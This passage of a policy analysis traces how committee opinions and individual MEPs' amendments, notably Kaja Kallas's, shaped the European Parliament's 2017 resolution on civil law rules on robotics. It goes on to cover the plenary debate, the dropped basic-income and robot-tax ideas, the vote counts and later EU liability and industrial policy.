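Paragraph 22, on technical standards, has at least three sources. The request for the Commission to keep working on international harmonisation came from Delvaux's draft. IMCO added the aims of fostering innovation and protecting consumers, and welcomed a new technical committee on robotics at the International Organization for Standardization. At least part of the remaining text came from a JURI amendment that Kallas co-signed. The paragraph also supports open standards and lawful reverse-engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works). ITRE's opinion shares little with paragraph 22 beyond the phrase "open standards".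 Kallas therefore had some influence on the paragraph as an individual member, but not through the ITRE opinion.

Paragraphs 37 and 38 concern people who depend on robotic prostheses or other vital devices. If a manufacturer goes out of business, the wearer of an artificial arm may have nobody to repair the arm or its software. Paragraph 37 states that such people need lasting access to maintenance and updates. Paragraph 38 recommends independent bodies that could take over this work, and suggests that manufacturers give them design instructions and source code, much as publishers deposit books in a national library.

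Reimon had proposed almost all of this in ITRE, including the comparison with a library. He also wanted the wearer to own the whole device, including its source code. ITRE adopted none of it. IMCO received a similar amendment and kept only the opening sentence, which became paragraph 37 word for word.

The reference to independent bodies in paragraph 38 is in neither committee's opinion, so it must have entered the resolution another way. Its wording is slightly closer to Reimon's amendment than to the one in IMCO. A Green member of JURI may have tabled Reimon's amendment again. Max Andersson, the Greens' shadow rapporteur in JURI, had proposed that medical devices preserve their users' autonomy and self-determination, a concern also found in Reimon's amendment. Felix Reda, who followed the file for the Greens in IMCO, also took part in JURI's final vote.

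### Comparison with IMCO and LIBE

IMCO is the fairest comparison because it had the same procedural rights as ITRE. It contributed almost all of the resolution's paragraph 4, all of paragraphs 5 and 37, part of paragraph 22 and half of recital I. About 185 of its words appear in nearly identical form, compared with 213 of ITRE's. IMCO's opinion was longer, with nine recitals and seventeen paragraphs, so JURI used a smaller share of it.

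However, IMCO's contribution could have affected companies more directly. Under paragraph 4, a manufacturer would need testing, certification and market approval in only one member state, which would save time and money for companies that had to repeat tests in several countries. The paragraph also includes IMCO's call for effective market surveillance, but JURI left out its requests for legal remedies and for national powers to order recalls and punish infringements. ITRE's passage on SPARC could also have had a practical effect, but only if the EU increased the programme's budget.

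LIBE had more of its wording adopted than either of them. Its wording appears in at least six paragraphs of the resolution (11, 18 to 21, and 30), on subjects from ethics to drones. Its stronger rights as an associated committee may have helped. Privacy and data protection were also already prominent in the rapporteur's draft, so LIBE's suggestions fit easily into it. But the resolution does not include LIBE's demand for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

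The European Parliament's official summary of the resolution suggests which passages its staff considered important. It has a separate paragraph on mutual recognition and approval in a single member state, both of which came from IMCO. Of the five passages copied from ITRE, it includes only the request for more SPARC funding.

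## Other amendments, the votes and what followed

Kallas could also influence the resolution as an individual member by proposing amendments to Delvaux's draft in JURI. Her name is on 52 of the amendments dated 26 October 2016, thirteen days after ITRE's vote. Several dealt with subjects on which the ITRE opinion took no position, such as strict liability and the European agency.

She signed thirteen of the 52 with two Dutch members of ALDE, Marietje Schaake and Matthijs van Miltenburg. Parltrack lists the same thirteen in *21 Amendments of Marietje SCHAAKE related to 2015/2103(INL)* and *Activities of Matthijs van MILTENBURG related to 2015/2103(INL)*. She signed at least seven of the others alone.

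### Wording that Parliament adopted

| Place in the resolution | Amendment | Signed with Schaake and van Miltenburg | What Parliament adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital H, machine learning | 23 | Yes | All of it |
| Recital I, effects on employment | 24 | Yes | All of it, as the first clause |
| Recital J, automation and jobs | 26 | Yes | All of it, with one phrase corrected |
| Recital N, data protection | 49 | No | Most of it, without "data ownership" |
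| Recital U, the need for rules | 77 | Yes | Most of it |
| Recital X, a cautious approach | 87 | No | Nearly all of it |
| Recital Y, starting with civil liability | 90 | No | All of it |
| Paragraph 2, register of robots | 141 | No | The limit to certain kinds of robot |
| Paragraph 41, training | 280 | No | The request for flexible education systems |
| Paragraph 51, request for a law | 304 | No | The addition of guidelines and codes of conduct |
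| Paragraph 57, insurance | 328 | No | The reference to everyone responsible |
| Paragraph 59(a), compulsory insurance | 336 | No | The limit to certain kinds of robot |

Recitals H and J and the first clause of recital I contain about 165 words from the joint amendments. The whole ITRE opinion supplied 213 words of the resolution.

The evidence for the recitals is strong, because the European Parliament's official list of the first 132 amendments contains no other proposal with the same wording. Recital I even kept the awkward phrase that "assessments" of economic shifts "need to be assessed". The changes to the numbered paragraphs are harder to attribute, since another member may have proposed the same limits.

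The joint amendment's wording is probably Schaake's, with Kallas signing in support. Schaake had proposed almost the same text as recital H in IMCO on 7 September 2016, seven weeks earlier.

Recital J is fairly optimistic about automation. It concedes that low-skilled jobs are more vulnerable, but suggests that robots could bring production back to the EU and free people from monotonous work. It also cites unnamed research showing that employment grows faster in occupations that use computers more. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show that automation creates jobs overall, because people in other occupations could lose theirs.

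Recital U is an example of how JURI combined texts. Delvaux had written that rules on liability and ethics "are necessary", while Kallas and her colleagues wanted to call rules on liability, transparency and accountability "useful". The final recital uses both adjectives in an ungrammatical sentence.

Kallas alone proposed the addition to recital X, which asks for caution in future initiatives "so as to ensure that we do not stifle innovation". ITRE had used similar words in its recommendation on legal certainty, which JURI did not add to the annex. Kallas's amendment put the idea in the resolution, but in a recital rather than in the instructions for a future law.

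Kallas's changes on insurance could have affected companies more directly. Delvaux had suggested that a robot's producer might have to insure it. Kallas replaced this with a system that would take into account "all potential responsibilities in the chain", which could include those of a programmer, an owner or a user. She also limited compulsory insurance to kinds of robot for which it was "relevant and necessary". Legislators could then require insurance for a delivery robot on a public pavement but not for a small robot vacuum cleaner.

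According to Parltrack, her amendment to the request for a law would have made new legislation depend on how mature autonomous robots had become. Parliament added guidelines and codes of conduct, as she had proposed, but left out that condition.

### Compromises and defeats

Delvaux had called for the creation of a European agency, but Kallas, Schaake and van Miltenburg wanted to delete the whole section on it. Under the European Parliament's final text, the Commission only has to "consider" designating one. In the next paragraph, Parliament still argues for a proper budget and staff, which makes its retreat from Delvaux's position look smaller.

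The provisions on strict liability changed more. Delvaux wanted strict liability to apply "as a rule". Kallas proposed deleting that request from the body and the annex. Recital Y no longer includes the suggestion that strict liability may be the best starting point. The resolution leaves the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which focuses on the person best able to reduce the risks and deal with the consequences.

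If a warehouse robot injured a worker, strict liability would require the worker to prove the injury and its link to the robot's harmful functioning. Under risk management, a court would also have to decide who could have minimised the danger. That might be the manufacturer, or the warehouse operator who controlled where people walked.

Rather than ask for the deletion of electronic persons, Kallas proposed that the Commission assess the advantages and disadvantages of a legal status for autonomous robots, with particular attention to ethics and liability. The resolution lists the status as an option to explore "in the long run" and drops Delvaux's reference to "specific rights and obligations". According to Genethique's *European Parliament*, a compromise amendment that JURI adopted on 12 January 2017 already included this delay. JURI adopted 64 such compromises, so it is difficult to credit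 individual members with the softer wording.

The same caution applies to Delvaux's recital warning about human survival, which the three liberals wanted to delete. The final version, recital P, states only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

Two other amendments explain this result better. Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, had proposed cutting everything after the prediction about AI's abilities. Delvaux herself had proposed replacing "within the space of a few decades" with a long-term perspective. Recital P combines the two changes. Parliament kept some of the concern elsewhere in the resolution, calling for humans to keep control over intelligent machines "at all times" and, in paragraph 7, for research into long-term risks.

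The three liberals proposed removing the heading "Care robots" and the warning that replacing people with robots could dehumanise care. Parliament kept both, but added that robots could help care assistants and give medical staff more time for diagnosis.

Kallas's amendment to delete paragraph 52 also failed. Under that paragraph, a future law may not restrict compensation for harm other than property damage merely because a robot caused it. Deleting it would have left lawmakers freer to cap compensation for injuries.

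### The debate of 15 February 2017

Kallas spoke in the debate as ITRE's rapporteur, according to the European Parliament's official record, *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki (debata)* (2017). She argued that books and films were good for starting emotional discussions about robots but not for making policy, and that anyone who thought of robots in terms of *Star Wars* and *Terminator* would "get it wrong".

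Part of her speech repeated the opinion. She wanted robots to complement people and called for a pro-innovation policy "not only in words but also in action". The resolution before Parliament included the first idea but not ITRE's paragraph on the second.

She went well beyond the opinion on liability. She objected to both electronic personality and strict liability because she thought they shifted all responsibility onto robots or manufacturers. The objection is stronger against electronic personality, because a robot's maker and owner might have less reason to prevent accidents if the robot alone had to pay. But strict liability need not make the manufacturer solely responsible, and Delvaux's plan divided responsibility among the people involved, including those who trained the robot.

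Kallas also warned that a tax on robots would "simply kill innovation" and drive engineers out of Europe, but she gave no evidence for this. A tax on using robots would apply to imported ones too, so developers could not avoid it by moving abroad, although the tax could reduce the European market for their products.

She later asked Jiří Maštálka, a Czech member of the left-wing GUE/NGL, whether machines had not taken over back-breaking work and freed people to do something else. He agreed, citing Karl Marx's view that machines give people their own time.

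Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, credited Kallas as the first in the debate to say that everyone wanted to promote innovation. He was reluctant to promise a law, saying the Commission needed wider consultation and more analysis before deciding whether to legislate. He pointed to existing rules on machinery and product safety, a consultation that covered liability for autonomous systems, and a review of the 1985 product liability directive. Jan Philipp Albrecht, speaking for the Greens, was surprised by this reluctance and wanted immediate answers on liability and safety standards.

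### Basic income and a tax on robots

JURI's report had included two controversial ideas about paying for social security if robots took people's jobs. One recital raised the possibility of taxing work done by robots, or charging a fee for using them, to support and retrain the unemployed. The wording came from Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member who sat with no political group.

The other idea was a debate on a general basic income. On the eve of the vote, Reda (2017) reported in *Ensuring people's self-determination in the age of robotics and artificial intelligence* that JURI, in paragraph 44, called for a discussion of new forms of employment and of whether existing tax and welfare systems could last. Heidi Hautala, a Finnish Green, told the plenary that this discussion would include the possible introduction of a basic income.

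The liberals had disagreed about basic income in JURI. Schaake and van Miltenburg had proposed an inclusive debate on it, in wording that resembled the clause JURI adopted. Kallas did not sign their amendment, and her own replaced basic income with reform of the labour market and social protection.

The full Parliament removed both ideas on 16 February. Paragraph 44 now ends with a request that the Commission study different scenarios for social security. Deleting the recital on taxing robots also removed Delvaux's warning that machines might take over much human work. Kallas, Schaake and van Miltenburg had tried to replace that warning with what became recital J. JURI had included both their text and a version of the warning, but the plenary kept only their text.

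In response to the result, Delvaux tweeted that she was "disappointed because of the coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income provided for in robotics report*. She blamed ALDE, the EPP and the ECR.

EPP members had given their reasons the day before. Boni preferred programmes to help workers through the transition. Pavel Svoboda thought that basic income and legal status for robots went too far beyond the foreseeable future, and Jiří Pospíšil argued that basic income had nothing to do with civil law. Guillaume Balas, a French socialist, answered such objections by pointing out that the report called only for reflection and would not oblige anyone to introduce a basic income.

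Delvaux's complaint is fair about basic income, since the deleted clause asked only for a debate. But Parliament was still willing to consider the effects of robots on employment. It kept requests for the Commission to monitor which jobs robots create and destroy, and to examine what might happen to social security.

The speeches in the debate fit her account of the EPP better than her account of the ECR and ALDE. The ECR's Angel Dzhambazki and Arne Gericke attacked the timing of the proposal, its cost to consumers and legal personality for robots, but did not mention basic income. Kallas attacked a robot tax, while the main ALDE speaker, Jasenko Selimovic, talked about healthcare.

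Opponents of electronic person status were less successful, and the option remained in the resolution. Gericke asked members to support five amendments on the subject. Marijana Petir of the EPP also wanted to remove the status, and José Bové, a French Green, agreed with them.

### Two versions of the final vote

Agence Europe reported that Parliament adopted the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's summary gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The first count is probably correct. The totals, 604 and 609, are close enough that the counts could be from two votes in the same sitting, so the summary may give the result of a vote on part of the text.

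Either result met the required majority of 376, but Delvaux would have had 75 votes to spare with 451 and only 20 with 396. At 396, the resolution would have failed if 21 supporters had abstained. A narrow margin would have given the larger groups a strong position to demand changes.

### Liability law after the resolution

Parltrack lists the Commission's formal reply to Parliament as SP(2017)310. The Commission never proposed the directive on civil law rules for robots that Parliament had requested.

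Criticism of electronic persons continued in April 2018, when 162 experts objected to Parliament's recommendations in an open letter to the Commission. Delvaux replied that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had asked only for an analysis, according to Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*.

Parliament returned to liability in October 2020, with Voss as rapporteur. It stated that AI systems have no legal personality, in line with Kallas's earlier objection to electronic personality. But it also asked for strict liability, which she had opposed, for operators of high-risk AI systems. According to Parltrack, it wanted a full list of these systems that the Commission would review at least every six months.

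The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in September 2022. The directive would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove that someone was at fault, rather than imposing general strict liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The Product Liability Directive of 2024 did become law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product and lets courts consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. This partly addresses Delvaux's concern about robots that learn to behave dangerously after leaving the factory. The victim must still prove a defect, although a court may presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

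The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, a safety law, contains a few requirements for "autonomous" and "self-learning" machinery but does not use the terms "smart robots" or "AI", according to *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, a 2024 law article.

### Industrial policy after the resolution

On 12 February 2019 Parliament adopted a resolution on a comprehensive European industrial policy for AI and robotics. ITRE led the work, and the rapporteur was Ashley Fox, who had been the ECR's shadow rapporteur on Kallas's opinion. The 2019 resolution was much closer to the industrial strategy ITRE had requested in 2016 than anything in Delvaux's resolution.

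The shared committee and Fox's return show continuity, but they do not prove that the opinion led to the later resolution. Kallas left Parliament in September 2018. The Commission published an AI strategy in April 2018, and competition with the United States and China gave Parliament an obvious reason to act. ITRE might well have written the 2019 text without the 2016 opinion.

Foreign takeovers are a similar case. Werner had brought concern about them into the opinion, and in 2019 the EU created a framework for screening foreign investments that included robotics among the technologies governments could consider. But the takeover of Kuka had worried governments as well as members of ITRE, and France, Germany and Italy had asked the Commission in February 2017 for stronger powers over such takeovers.

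In January 2025 the Commission promised an action plan for robotics, more than eight years after ITRE had asked for a strategy. Kallas was by then a Commission vice-president, but her portfolio was foreign and security policy.
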